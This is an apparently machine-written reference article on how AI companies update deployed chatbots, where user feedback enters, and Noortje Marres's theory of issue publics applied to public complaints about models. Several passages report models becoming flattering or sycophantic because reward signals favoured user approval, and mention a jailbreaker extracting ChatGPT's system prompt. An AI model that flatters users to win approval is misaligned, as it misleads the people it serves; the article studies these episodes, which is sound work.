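# Public social media feedback on deployed AI models and Marres's theory of material participation

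## How deployed models are updated and where user feedback can enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to answer what a person types. People who dislike how one of these models behaves often complain in public by posting screenshots, starting hashtags, repeating one another's tests and signing petitions, usually without the company asking them to.

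The sociologist Noortje Marres argues that publics form around problems that existing institutions have not settled, and that the objects and formats people use to take part shape what their participation can do. A format is a repeatable way of taking part, such as clicking thumbs-down or posting a screenshot. If Marres is right, whether a complaint about a chatbot arrives as a click or as a viral post should matter a good deal. Checking this requires knowing something about what happens inside a company between a complaint and a changed model.

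### From base model to release

A deployed model is one that people outside the company are already using. Its behaviour changes when the company releases a new version or edits the instructions given to the model; it does not normally retrain itself as people chat with it. Companies make these changes often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list more than a dozen product changes for October 2026, including the addition of a new model, GPT-6, to ordinary chats.

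OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, describes in detail how the company makes such updates. Each update starts from a base model that has finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then applies supervised fine-tuning, training the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models.

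Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

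The signals carry different weights, and changing a weight can change the model's behaviour even when the signals stay the same. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an answer's total reward is its accuracy score plus *w* times its approval score. A frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When *w* is 0.2, the frank answer has the higher reward, 0.88 against 0.78. When *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer does, with 1.05 against 1.00. Training starts to push the model towards flattery once *w* exceeds 0.4. Real systems combine their signals in more complicated ways, but they involve the same kind of trade-off.

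OpenAI's teams test many small training adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate update. A user who complains about "the new version" may therefore be reacting to a combination of changes that each looked fine when tested alone.

The candidate then goes through review. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, without live users. Internal experts also talk to it, hoping to catch problems the automated tests miss, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release. In May 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) were used more to track progress than to stop a launch.

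The last step before the release decision is a small A/B test. A few users get the new version, and staff compare it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People at the company then decide whether to release it. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

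OpenAI has since added a test that is closer to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove the old model's answer, have the candidate model write a new one and look for bad behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts of how often a fault would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. The method cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so the public may find those first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and if each had sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would have appeared 2,500 times each week.

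### The system prompt

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without further training by editing its system prompt, a block of text that the company supplies to the model at the start of every conversation. *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives two typical uses: supplying up-to-date information such as the current date, and encouraging habits such as a standard format for computer code.

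Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three dated prompts for one model. The October version added a rule to write plainly and avoid stock phrases, along with guidance on medicine doses for children. The November version, ten days later, added a passage on helping people decide how to vote. The prompts also include news from June 2026, after the model's reliable knowledge ends at the end of May.

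Editing a prompt is fast because it doesn't change the numbers that make up the model, which are set through expensive training. The new text applies to the next conversation. One round of reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model at Meta used 256 high-end processors for one to two days, not counting testing. Even a rollback, which replaces a new version with the previous one and needs no training, takes longer than a prompt edit. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, then began a full rollback on Monday that took around 24 hours.

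System prompts can be edited quickly, but an edit may not work reliably or reach every user. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models often overlook instructions in their system prompts or fail to resolve conflicts between the prompt and the user. Anthropic's prompt edits apply to its website and phone apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

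Outsiders can sometimes read these edits, but they can rarely see changes made through training. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing current and past prompts for its consumer apps, though it does not publish those for its coding tool. For ChatGPT in April 2025, Willison (2025) had to rely on before-and-after copies obtained by a well-known jailbreaker. Outsiders may therefore be able to see when a public complaint leads to a new line in a prompt, but they usually won't see when one leads to a different reward weight unless the company writes about it.

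### Four ways in

Solicited feedback reaches a company through a feedback channel, which is a route the company provides for comments on a model, such as a rating button, a bug report form or a survey. Unsolicited feedback is criticism, tests or demands that people publish uninvited, in places the company did not set up for the purpose. The same person can produce both. Anthropic encourages people with complaints to use a feedback channel by including an instruction in its prompt for Claude Opus 5 that Claude can mention the thumbs-down button to anyone who seems unhappy.

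Ratings can enter training as a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can leave on answers from its Meta AI chatbot. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a second model to predict how likely an answer was to receive one. This prediction was one of three reward signals. The team compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in each version.

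In a live test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores also slipped. When the team weighted the signal too heavily, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The predictor also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom reward them. The people who tapped a heart were reacting to one answer, not asking for these changes, but the company's procedure turned their reactions into a general instruction.

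Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on false answers to help make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. But they also argue that feedback buttons steer people towards brief, individual remarks about performance.

Ratings can also help a company decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI uses them this way in A/B tests, and Meta's experience suggests they can be used earlier. Han and colleagues used the heart predictor to score ten successive versions of their chatbot and compared the scores with the change in hearts once users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. A company could therefore use old ratings to reject a candidate before any user tries it, although the team advises against relying on this score alone because it mostly captures positive tone.

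User feedback can enter a third way, through staff who read what users write. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

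Months later, after users and staff had noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its training data, but the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so the company added an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool as a stopgap. Users' complaints about familiarity had prompted the investigation, and an employee's own observation led it to focus on goblins. OpenAI does not specify whether those first complaints came through a form or from public posts.

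Public posts are the fourth way for user feedback to enter, and the least orderly. During the flattery episode of April 2025, an OpenAI employee announced the first fix in a public post, and Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* ended with thanks to everyone who had "spoken up". The company had clearly noticed the posts, but it is harder to tell how much they influenced it, since staff were also watching usage data and other internal signals that weekend.

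OpenAI's account of its update process includes no regular step for reading public posts. The process automatically counts each thumbs-down along with many others, and these ratings can affect a model before release. A social media post usually concerns a model that is already out, and it has no effect until somebody at the company, perhaps prompted by a reporter, decides that it matters. But a post can explain what is wrong, and other people can see it, test its claims and add to it.

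### Five levels of change

Companies' responses to complaints vary widely in depth. This reference uses its own scale, given below, to compare them. For example, suppose a user in Cardiff posts a screenshot with the comment, "I write to it in Welsh and since Tuesday it answers in English."

| Level | What the company does | A response to the Welsh complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs a fault or explains the behaviour | Staff fix a broken language setting in the app, or post instructions for changing it |
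| 2 | Changes a prompt or setting | A new line in the system prompt tells the model to answer in the user's language |
| 3 | Rolls back the model or restores access to an old one | Users get last week's version again |
| 4 | Changes training signals or release tests | Training penalises answers in the wrong language, and every later candidate has to pass a Welsh test |
| 5 | Changes a decision about purpose, retirement or rules | The company's published rules now guarantee an answer in the user's language, or it withdraws the model from public services in Wales |

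Real cases fit the scale, though some take judgment to place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in February 2026 the company restored a setting for how long one model thinks before it answers, after lowering it by accident. Although this changed a setting, it counts as a level 1 repair because it only returned the product to what the company had intended. The January 2026 prompt edit that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational belongs at level 2. In the goblin case, the stopgap instruction was a level 2 change and the removal of the reward signal was a level 4 change. Dropping an optional personality counts as a change of setting, because retirement at level 5 refers to whole models. A company can also move in different directions at different levels. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 after users asked for it back (level 3), then retired it in February 2026 (level 5).

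The levels measure only the depth of a change. A one-line prompt edit may affect far more people than a new rule about a rare situation, and a deep change may be a bad one. The level of a change also doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags, and it did not mention complaints. Some changes to the Model Spec in September 2025 drew on public input, but OpenAI had gathered that input through its own process. When the company wrote in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, it did not say whether that meant ratings, emails or angry posts. Crediting a change to unsolicited feedback requires further evidence, such as the order of events or an account from the people who made the decision.

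## Marres's theory of issue publics and material participation

Marres built her theory on a 1920s dispute about whether ordinary people can have a useful say in a society too complicated for any of them to understand. The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that they could. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that democratic theory relied on citizens with informed opinions about everything from tariffs to transport, and that no such citizens existed. He concluded that officials should make policy with the help of experts, and that the public should step in only when officials got stuck, and then only to back one side.

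The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Marres set out her reading of this reply in her doctoral thesis, *No Issue, No Public* (2005), and developed it in the book *Material Participation* (2012). On her reading, Dewey reversed Lippmann's argument by claiming that problems too complex for existing institutions bring a public into being.

### How a problem creates a public

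*On the Legitimate Means for Political Action* (2024), an article that criticises Marres, illustrates her account with petrochemical companies that dump waste in a wood. The state's waste-disposal system fails to stop them. Neighbours notice a smell, farmers downstream draw poisoned water for their crops, and the toxins eventually reach the sea, where they threaten the catch of fishing communities on the other side of the world. The unsettled problem, which Marres calls an issue, turns these previously unconnected people into an issue public.

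Members of such a group may want incompatible things. The fishing communities might call for a ban on every chemical that harms fish, while the farmers want only water they can use and may be polluting the river with their own pesticides. Marres treats this conflict as a normal part of an issue.

In *Front-staging Nonhumans*, Marres (2010) reads Dewey as saying that a public forms only when the consequences of an action are harmful, long-lasting, widespread and indirect, meaning that they fall on people who could not control the action. One odd answer from a chatbot does not meet these conditions, but an update that keeps spoiling the work of thousands of people might. Paying subscribers fit the account imperfectly, because they deal directly with the company and Dewey was thinking of third parties. But they have no part in deciding what an update changes, and Marres emphasizes that lack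 of control.

People affected by a problem like this are insiders, because it affects their livelihood in a broad sense, but they are also outsiders, because they control neither its source nor the resources needed to deal with it. For example, a translator whose chatbot starts dropping sentences can't just watch, because her work depends on the chatbot. But she can't inspect its training or bring back the old version, and she may not know whether anyone else has noticed the problem.

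Dewey concluded that publics need media, and Marres gives two reasons. First, indirect effects spread across long distances and existing social groups, so nobody may recognise that they share a cause until somebody documents them. Second, the people affected are strangers with no shared meeting place or vocabulary, so they can't recognise themselves as a group until the effects become widely visible. A posted screenshot can help with both problems because it records a fault and lets the poster learn from replies that others have the same one.

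Carrigan (2019), in *The analytical space where ‘publics’ meet ‘problems’*, quotes a passage from *Material Participation* in which Marres argues that issues are not simply "out there" for experts to understand, but also require people to mobilise. A doubling of a model's error rate, for example, becomes a public issue only if people start to treat it as one. People can also mobilise around a decline they have misjudged.

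In Marres's account, a public then has to move the issue away from the institution that is mishandling it and find one that can settle it. She calls a settlement democratic only if the issue was first open to outsiders who could challenge how the institution defines the problem. *On the Legitimate Means for Political Action* describes this as a claim about knowledge: an institution that excludes outsiders will misunderstand the issue and so can't really solve it. Moving the issue is unusually hard for users of a deployed model, because the company that mishandled it is usually the only organisation that can retrain the model. Users can appeal to journalists, regulators or a rival company, but none of these can restore the old version themselves.

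### Participation through objects

Political theorists have mostly treated participation as talk. Marres and Lezaun (2011), in *Materials and Devices of the Public*, trace this view back to Aristotle, who thought people entered politics by leaving household and work behind. Sociologists of technology had already challenged it by showing that objects can have political effects. The best-known example is the road bridges on Long Island that kept out buses, and with them many Black visitors. Such effects usually depended on going unnoticed. Marres and Lezaun are more interested in objects that people openly present as ways to take part in public affairs.

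Marres calls this material participation, meaning taking part in public affairs through objects, devices and everyday actions as well as through debate. Her main case is carbon accounting, the practice of counting the emissions from ordinary activities. *The costs of public involvement* (Marres, 2011) begins with the Green Orb, a teapot light that Chris Adams described on a blog in April 2009. The light used live data on the British power grid to glow green when there was spare capacity and red when there was not, so people in an office could glance at it and decide whether to put the kettle on.

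Marres describes two steps by which the light turns making tea into environmental action. The light first breaks the routine into parts that tea drinkers normally ignore, such as the electricity supply, the emissions from generating it and the time of day. It then reassembles the routine so that people can take those parts into account. Someone who sees red and waits has done something for the environment, at least by the light's own measure. If boiling a kettle used 0.1 kilowatt-hours and the grid emitted 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour at six o'clock but 300 at seven, waiting an hour would save 20 grams.

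The tea drinker still makes the same tea with the same kettle. Marres calls this the "change of no change", adapting a phrase of Donna Haraway's. With the light, people can take the environmental impact of an activity into account and reduce it without changing the activity itself.

Marres uses the term codification for the way a device like the light defines what counts as taking part, in this case a small and easy act. She also finds codification in a diagram from a 2007 climate campaign by the Mayor of London. The diagram ranked environmental actions Londoners might take by effort, from trying not to use a hosepipe to installing a renewable energy source, and used willingness to take them as a measure of commitment. It suggested that more people will take part if taking part is easier. Marres traces this idea to liberal political theory, which assumed that participation must be made easy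 for busy people, and to advertisements for labour-saving appliances.

In a trial at BP petrol stations, people who had signed up to an online carbon-trading platform used their Nectar loyalty cards when buying petrol, and the system could automatically deduct the carbon from their personal accounts. The project's leader told Marres that participants "didn't even need to know that they were participating in it".

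### Devices that put the effort on show

Other people used carbon accounting in almost the opposite way, an approach Marres sums up as "the more invested, the more engaged". One family kept a blog about making its house in Hedgerley Wood, in rural Buckinghamshire, greener. A post on installing a ground heat pump included a photograph of men digging trenches, a bill for £13,071 and the remark that the garden might look like a First World War zone. The family also reported the emissions saved, but it proudly displayed the cost, work and mess.

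The Hackney-Islington Carbon Rationing Action Group, in London, shared its members' difficulties. One had spent a cold winter on a boat without mains electricity. A gardener couldn't give up her car because she had to move bags of soil for work. Members also discussed whether people on green electricity tariffs deserved a discount on their carbon count. After looking at what one supplier was contributing, they decided that 10% was the most they could justify. The coordinator, John Ackers, admitted to Marres that tracking train tickets and energy bills was a nuisance. But it allowed the group to ask, "if we can do it, without any resources, why can't government and industry?"

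The teapot light prompts a person to ask whether now is a good time to boil the kettle. Members of the Hackney group kept records of how hard it was to cut their own emissions, which led them to ask who should bear the costs of climate change. Marres argues that this opens up a politics of redistribution well beyond the household, although she doesn't show that government or industry acted in response.

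Both approaches grew out of carbon accounting, and Marres warns against treating a form of participation as built into a technology. Adams, for example, thought that placing the teapot light in a busy shared office would also help start conversations about climate change. So a format shapes participation without fully determining it. The same should apply to a screenshot, which one person may post as a joke and another may file as evidence.

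Marres takes a second concept, co-articulation, from the sociologist Michel Callon, who used it to describe the European carbon market as business, research and public involvement at once. It means that one act counts as participation and also as something else, such as consumption, innovation or unpaid work. A smart electricity meter makes this visible by showing kilowatts, pounds and carbon dioxide together. A person who turns down the heating after reading it saves money and helps the climate, and may also be testing a new product.

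Some critics said carbon accounting turned citizens into bookkeepers, while others said it made home life political. Marres thinks the same device can do both, and that how people use it determines which effect dominates. Her two contrasting approaches also show that people can combine participation and cost in different ways. In the petrol-station trial the aim was to make every cost as small as possible, while in Hedgerley Wood it was to record every cost.

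Participation described as "easy" can also involve hidden work. Marres draws on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that appliances sold as saving labour often created more of it for housewives. Washing machines, for example, helped increase the amount of laundry. The petrol-station trial relied on the idea of an average card user, but most of its participants were enthusiasts who liked being among the first to try new forms of data collection. Reports commissioned for the wider carbon-trading project found that cutting emissions at home would cost people more than expected.

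### From household devices to online formats

Marres's work on household objects was already closely connected to the internet. The teapot light used live online data, and she knew of it through a blog post. She also counted green-living blogs and websites for managing personal carbon budgets among the devices of carbon accounting. In *Public (Im)potence*, Marres (2006) had already described mass demonstrations and opinion polls as formats that let a public act when no single person is acting. Her work on issue mapping, which traces disputes through online data, also addressed the problem that platforms themselves affect what that data contains.

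*Infrastructural Participation in Digital Societies* (Marres, Winthereik and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger change to the theory. Owning a teapot light is optional, but people who want to park on some London streets now have to use an app. The article opens with a disused payment machine on which somebody had written "No phone!!" It defines infrastructural participation as the structured activities people must carry out every day to keep digital systems running or improve them, such as filling in a form or clicking "I agree". It also mentions that large language models are trained on text taken from the web, which makes everyone who has written online a participant in AI development, whether they like it or not.

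They examine self-driving cars, school software, citizen science and data protection law, and identify four challenges. One, which they call resourcification, is that companies and governments use people's participation as a source of data, labour and attention. Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website for sorting scientific images and other data, had made almost 787 million classifications, which researchers can use to train algorithms to do the sorting. Another challenge is that public services come to depend on private companies. A third is that digital systems categorise people by what they do. For example, X, formerly Twitter, can assign a gender to users who haven't given one. The last is unequal knowledge, since companies know far more about these systems than their users do, and some people have less access or skill than others.

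The case of Danish schools shows how hard it can be to leave such an arrangement. In 2020, a parent in one municipality complained that using Google's Chromebook laptops exposed pupils' personal data. In 2022, the Danish data protection authority banned Chromebooks in that municipality's schools, and then in all Danish schools. In Marres's earlier terms, the parent had moved the issue to an institution with power to act. But the association of municipalities said Denmark couldn't run without big tech and asked for a change in the law to permit the data transfers. Pupils still had to use Google's services in 2025.

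As an alternative, Marres and colleagues propose epistemic participation, in which people without expert status take part as inquirers who produce knowledge and can use it. For example, European data protection law lets users of X request their data, which can show that an advertiser reached them because they resembled another account's followers. If many people make such requests and compare the results, they can learn how the platform works. Citizen science can also count, if volunteers help design a project and benefit from it. Marres and colleagues admit a drawback, which is that improving participation in this way requires people to do more of it.

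The distinction also applies to chatbots, though the article doesn't discuss complaints about them. People who click thumbs-down give a company data that only it can combine and interpret. Those who repeat a test, compare results and publish them learn something the company may not know, and others can check their findings. But the company can use the published test as free quality control, so publishing it can become another way of supplying the company with data.

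### Objections and replies

In *Participation as if Things Mattered*, an early review of *Material Participation*, the philosopher Gijs van Oenen (2012) doubts that material participation gives people any power. He complains that the teapot light lets people take part without thinking, so they learn nothing and don't become better able to judge or speak for themselves. He also can't see how they would tell a valid judgement from an invalid one. At worst, he argues, material participation is a feedback loop that any administrator or company can attach to its policies.

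The Hackney group is a good answer to the complaint about learning. Keeping accounts led its members to investigate an electricity supplier and argue about fairness. Van Oenen's complaint fits the petrol-station trial much better. On validity, Marres and Lezaun reply that a public's values and criteria emerge as it organises itself. This explains where the standards come from, but it doesn't show that they are good. Ten thousand people can agree that a model has become less capable and be wrong. Answering that kind of question requires ordinary measurement as well as Marres's approach.

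Marres has since moved much closer to van Oenen's worry about feedback loops. Resourcification, as Marres and colleagues describe it, is roughly what he feared, and they concede that evaluating participation had not been the main aim of research on material publics. They now suggest asking whether a system uses participation to serve the technology industry or society's own purposes. They therefore answer van Oenen with a way to tell bad cases from better ones instead of a general defence of material participation, as before.

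Marres requires institutions to open issues to the public, but *On the Legitimate Means for Political Action* objects that she sets no limits on what people may do after that, so the most powerful participants can win. Companies facing disputes over smoking, acid rain and climate change, for example, spent heavily to influence how the public understood those issues, and publicity helped them. The article attributes this omission to Marres's selective use of Dewey. She keeps his account of how publics form but discards his later discussion of democratic community, where he explains which methods democrats may use.

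Marres avoids fixed ideals because people in a dispute also fight over what words like "freedom" and "self-determination" mean, so a theorist can't use them as a neutral standard. That is a fair point about ideals, but it doesn't address unequal power. The objection about power is weaker if the theory is only meant to explain what happens, since a theory can correctly describe a contest that the strong tend to win, but it matters a great deal for judging outcomes. If a company changes its model after a loud campaign, it may have listened to the people with the most followers or to those who were rudest to its staff, and Marres's theory gives no grounds for calling that change legitimate.

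Marres also responds to two older objections to Dewey. The political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued that Dewey's focus on solving problems led in practice to rule by experts, and Yaron Ezrahi argued that nobody can trace harms neutrally, because people's interests and assumptions affect what they see as a harm. She responds by paying closer attention to objects and how they resist the purposes people assign to them, without assuming that the facts will settle the argument. For a chatbot, this means examining the disputed answers and asking who decided they were faults.

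Other critics who share Dewey's starting point argue that the publics that matter most are those that last. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to compromise, and organisations such as unions or churches teach their members how to do it. A public that gathers around a hashtag for a weekend doesn't have time to reach this kind of compromise. In the United States, doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued for about a decade over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys before they reached something most of them could accept.

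Marres can accept part of this. Dewey himself thought that a public had to organise to be effective, and the Hackney group held meetings. But Marres also gives a reason to think that loose publics have a strength. When something circulates in the media, nobody can tell how many people will eventually support it, and its targets have to reckon with that uncertainty. A company can count the 4,000 signatures on a petition, but not the people who will come to support a screenshot as it spreads. Loose publics may therefore be good at forcing a quick reaction but poor at negotiating a lasting rule. If so, how long a public lasts should matter as well as its format.

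Controversy can also narrow participation, a concern that Marres and other colleagues raised about AI disputes in 2025. Marres and colleagues analysed news articles and 838 tweets about the Danish school case and found that people mostly discussed whether the data transfers were legal, and much less what it means for public education to run on a private company's systems. Adults spoke for the children, who had no say. A controversy can attract a lot of attention while reducing a problem to the question that is easiest to argue about, so the number of posts doesn't measure how broadly people are debating an issue.

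### Four expectations

Marres offers no forecasting model, so the expectations below are this reference's own inferences from her work. They are worded so that actual cases can provide evidence against them.

| Expectation | Basis in Marres's work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publics form where feedback channels fail | Issue publics arise around problems that institutions have not settled | A large protest starts while a channel is visibly dealing with the same complaint |
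| The format limits what people can ask for | Codification | A company answers a demand that the format had no means of expressing |
| Low-effort formats yield shallow changes | The "change of no change" and its contrast with the Hackney group | Clicks or reposts alone bring about a level 4 or 5 change that the participants wanted |
| One act serves several purposes | Co-articulation | Complaints work purely as feedback, with no other use to the people who make them or to the company |

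The first expectation could easily become circular, because nothing can count against it if every outcry is taken as proof that a channel failed. "Failure" therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcry: the company has no channel for the complaint, the channel can't convey it, or people who use the channel get no visible answer. There is also a selection problem. Marres notes that Dewey expected industrial societies to produce too many publics, most of them hard to see. Well-known episodes can show that a channel failed before a protest, but we can learn little from them about failed channels that drew no protest.

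For the second expectation, it is useful to compare what people wanted with what their format could convey. People can use a rating button to show that they dislike an answer, but not to ask who should decide how the model behaves. A side-by-side test can show that two inputs get different treatment, which is stronger evidence of a fault, but it doesn't establish what fair treatment would be. If the expectation is right, people who want more than their format can convey will switch to another, perhaps by writing an open letter or taking the matter to a regulator. It would also support the expectation if a company responded only to the part of their concern that the format made visible.

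The third expectation covers only changes that participants sought. It excludes cases like the heart emojis that Han and colleagues studied at Meta, which contributed to a level 4 change that the users who tapped them hadn't asked for. The expectation also requires care in measuring effort, because reposting a test takes seconds, while designing it may take an evening and repeating it properly may take weeks. In a viral campaign, many people can each do a little work while a few do a lot, and the few may account for most of the campaign's effect.

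The fourth is the weakest prediction because almost any post has more than one purpose. Someone who shares an absurd answer may be both warning and entertaining others, and the post also gives the company a free bug report. It is more useful to ask which of these purposes the company responds to. For example, it might fix the bug and ignore the warning.

### Rival explanations

Companies might respond to complaints simply because they fear losing customers, whatever publics or formats are involved. This simpler account draws on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain for a while. On this account, the format of complaints matters only as a sign of how many users are about to leave. Evidence about cancellations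 would help show how much each theory explains. Hirschman's account explains less if a company gives way to people who pay nothing and have nowhere else to go, while Marres's adds little if the company acts only when subscribers start to leave.

Another possibility is that the company acted under commercial or press pressure, such as a private complaint from a large business customer or a reporter's request for comment. This only partly competes with an explanation based on issue publics, since Dewey's publics become visible through publicity. It is a real alternative if the coverage or the private complaint would have had the same effect without any posts from users. The order of events can help settle this, especially if the company had started to act before the posts spread.

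The effort each fix takes may explain the most. Editing a system prompt takes much less effort than retraining, so a company that always tries the easiest fix first will mostly make shallow changes, whatever format people use. This would look just like the third expectation coming true. We can tell the two explanations apart when a deeper change is easier to make than a shallow one. Changing a published rule about a model's behaviour is a level 5 decision, but the edit may take minutes, whereas a level 1 repair can take engineers weeks. If a company makes the repair but refuses to change the rule, effort can't be the whole explanation.

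## The feedback channels that AI companies provide

If Marres is right, we can expect people to protest in public where a company's feedback channels fail. OpenAI's first channels were fairly open. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, it invited reports of harmful answers in ordinary use and of risks it had not foreseen. Until the end of that year, it also ran a contest in which people described such risks in their own words on an online form. Winners received $500 of credit for OpenAI's services. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers remained after the contest ended.

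### ChatGPT's buttons in 2023

When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied these buttons in May 2023, clicking either thumb opened a box for written comments, with checkboxes for whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Users who had ChatGPT generate a second answer could also mark it as better than the first, worse or the same.

They recruited their 526 survey respondents through their own social media accounts, forums for ChatGPT users and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On Prolific they first asked people whether they used chatbots and sent feedback, then invited those who suited the study. This selected for people who send feedback, so the 84% of respondents who had used at least one of the feedback features can't be taken as an estimate for ChatGPT users in general. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men and a fifth had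 worked in AI or a related field. Fewer than 5% lived in North America.

The results are more useful for comparing the features with one another. Three quarters of respondents had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had rated a second answer and 29% had written a comment. Of those who had clicked a thumb, 53% did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Of those who had written a comment, 26% did so that often. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but the link was weak.

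Cooper and Zafiroglu scored the reasons given by the 152 people who had written comments, counting one point when a respondent chose a reason and two when the respondent named it as the main one. Contributing to AI development scored highest with 159 points, followed by commenting on their own use of ChatGPT (94), reporting technical faults (74) and suggesting new features (73). Social or ethical concerns scored 32.

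Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI, though 15 of those 17 were satisfied with the reply. When asked whether the company had dealt with their reason for writing, 29% thought it had, 24% thought it hadn't and almost half had no view. By this reference's definition, the channel was already failing most of the people who wrote, since they got no visible answer.

But there is little sign that this drove them away. Of 78 people who explained why they had never sent feedback, 27 didn't know they could, and only one was dissatisfied with ChatGPT and thought feedback would change nothing. About a fifth of all respondents had commented on ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on X, and ten of them had contacted OpenAI directly. The published results don't show whether people who posted publicly had tried the buttons first. They may have been escalating a complaint that OpenAI had ignored, or just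 chatting about a new product.

Cooper and Zafiroglu then examined the interface, using a framework by the sociologist Jenny Davis that describes how a design makes some actions easy and others hard or impossible. They concluded that ChatGPT's design encouraged simple, frequent comments from individuals about performance and discouraged group feedback and discussion among users. Users could not revise a rating after sending it, and only people who had prompted the model could use the buttons.

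The conclusion about groups is convincing because anyone could check it by looking at the screen. Twenty teachers who noticed the same fault could not sign one report or see one another's ratings. The claim that the design steered people towards writing about performance is harder to establish. The survey had no comparison group using a different form, and people who volunteer to improve a product may care mainly about whether it works. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that users wrote mostly about performance even though OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harm. The interface may have influenced them, or performance may have been what they wanted to write about.

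By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of categories instead of the open text box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked them to pick one. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe feedback narrowing steadily from free-form essays in the contest to text boxes, and then to single buttons that produce data OpenAI can easily use in training. Such ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

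### What users can send in 2026

OpenAI now offers more feedback options. A user who clicks thumbs-down can select an issue, such as "Safety or Legal concern". Users can also report shared conversations, advertisements, forum posts and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) through separate channels, and submit examples of disappointing answers through a form.

The 2023 study is therefore out of date on one point, because users now have a separate, labelled way to report harm. Its finding about individual feedback still largely holds, because most of these channels concern a single answer, conversation, GPT, advertisement or post. A translator who thinks ChatGPT has become careless over three months has to choose one bad sentence as an example, and the person reading her report sees only that sentence.

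Users can also share more than they intend when they send feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate answers, but the company may then train on the entire conversation attached to the rating. If someone who has opted out spends an hour discussing her divorce with ChatGPT, then gives the last answer a thumbs-down because it contains a wrong date, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

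Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons work similarly. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the full conversation for up to five years and may use it to train models. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are excluded unless the user has copied their contents into the chat. Anthropic applies the same limit to ratings from business customers and keeps bug reports for five years.

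The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are at the centre of three of the five episodes discussed later.

| Question | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| What can a user send? | Thumbs up or down, a safety or legal report, examples of disappointing answers | Thumbs up or down, bug reports |
| Does a rating cover the whole conversation? | Yes, the company may use all of it | Yes, including the user's custom styles and preferences |
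| May the company train on it? | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training | Yes, where the law permits |
| How long does the company keep it? | Its article on training data gives no period | Up to five years |
| Who can see it? | Reports through the web form are confidential to the reporter and OpenAI | Anthropic, after removing the link to the user's ID |

Other companies use the same basic format. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that Google's Gemini had buttons like ChatGPT's. Meta AI has hearts, which Han and colleagues turned into a reward signal.

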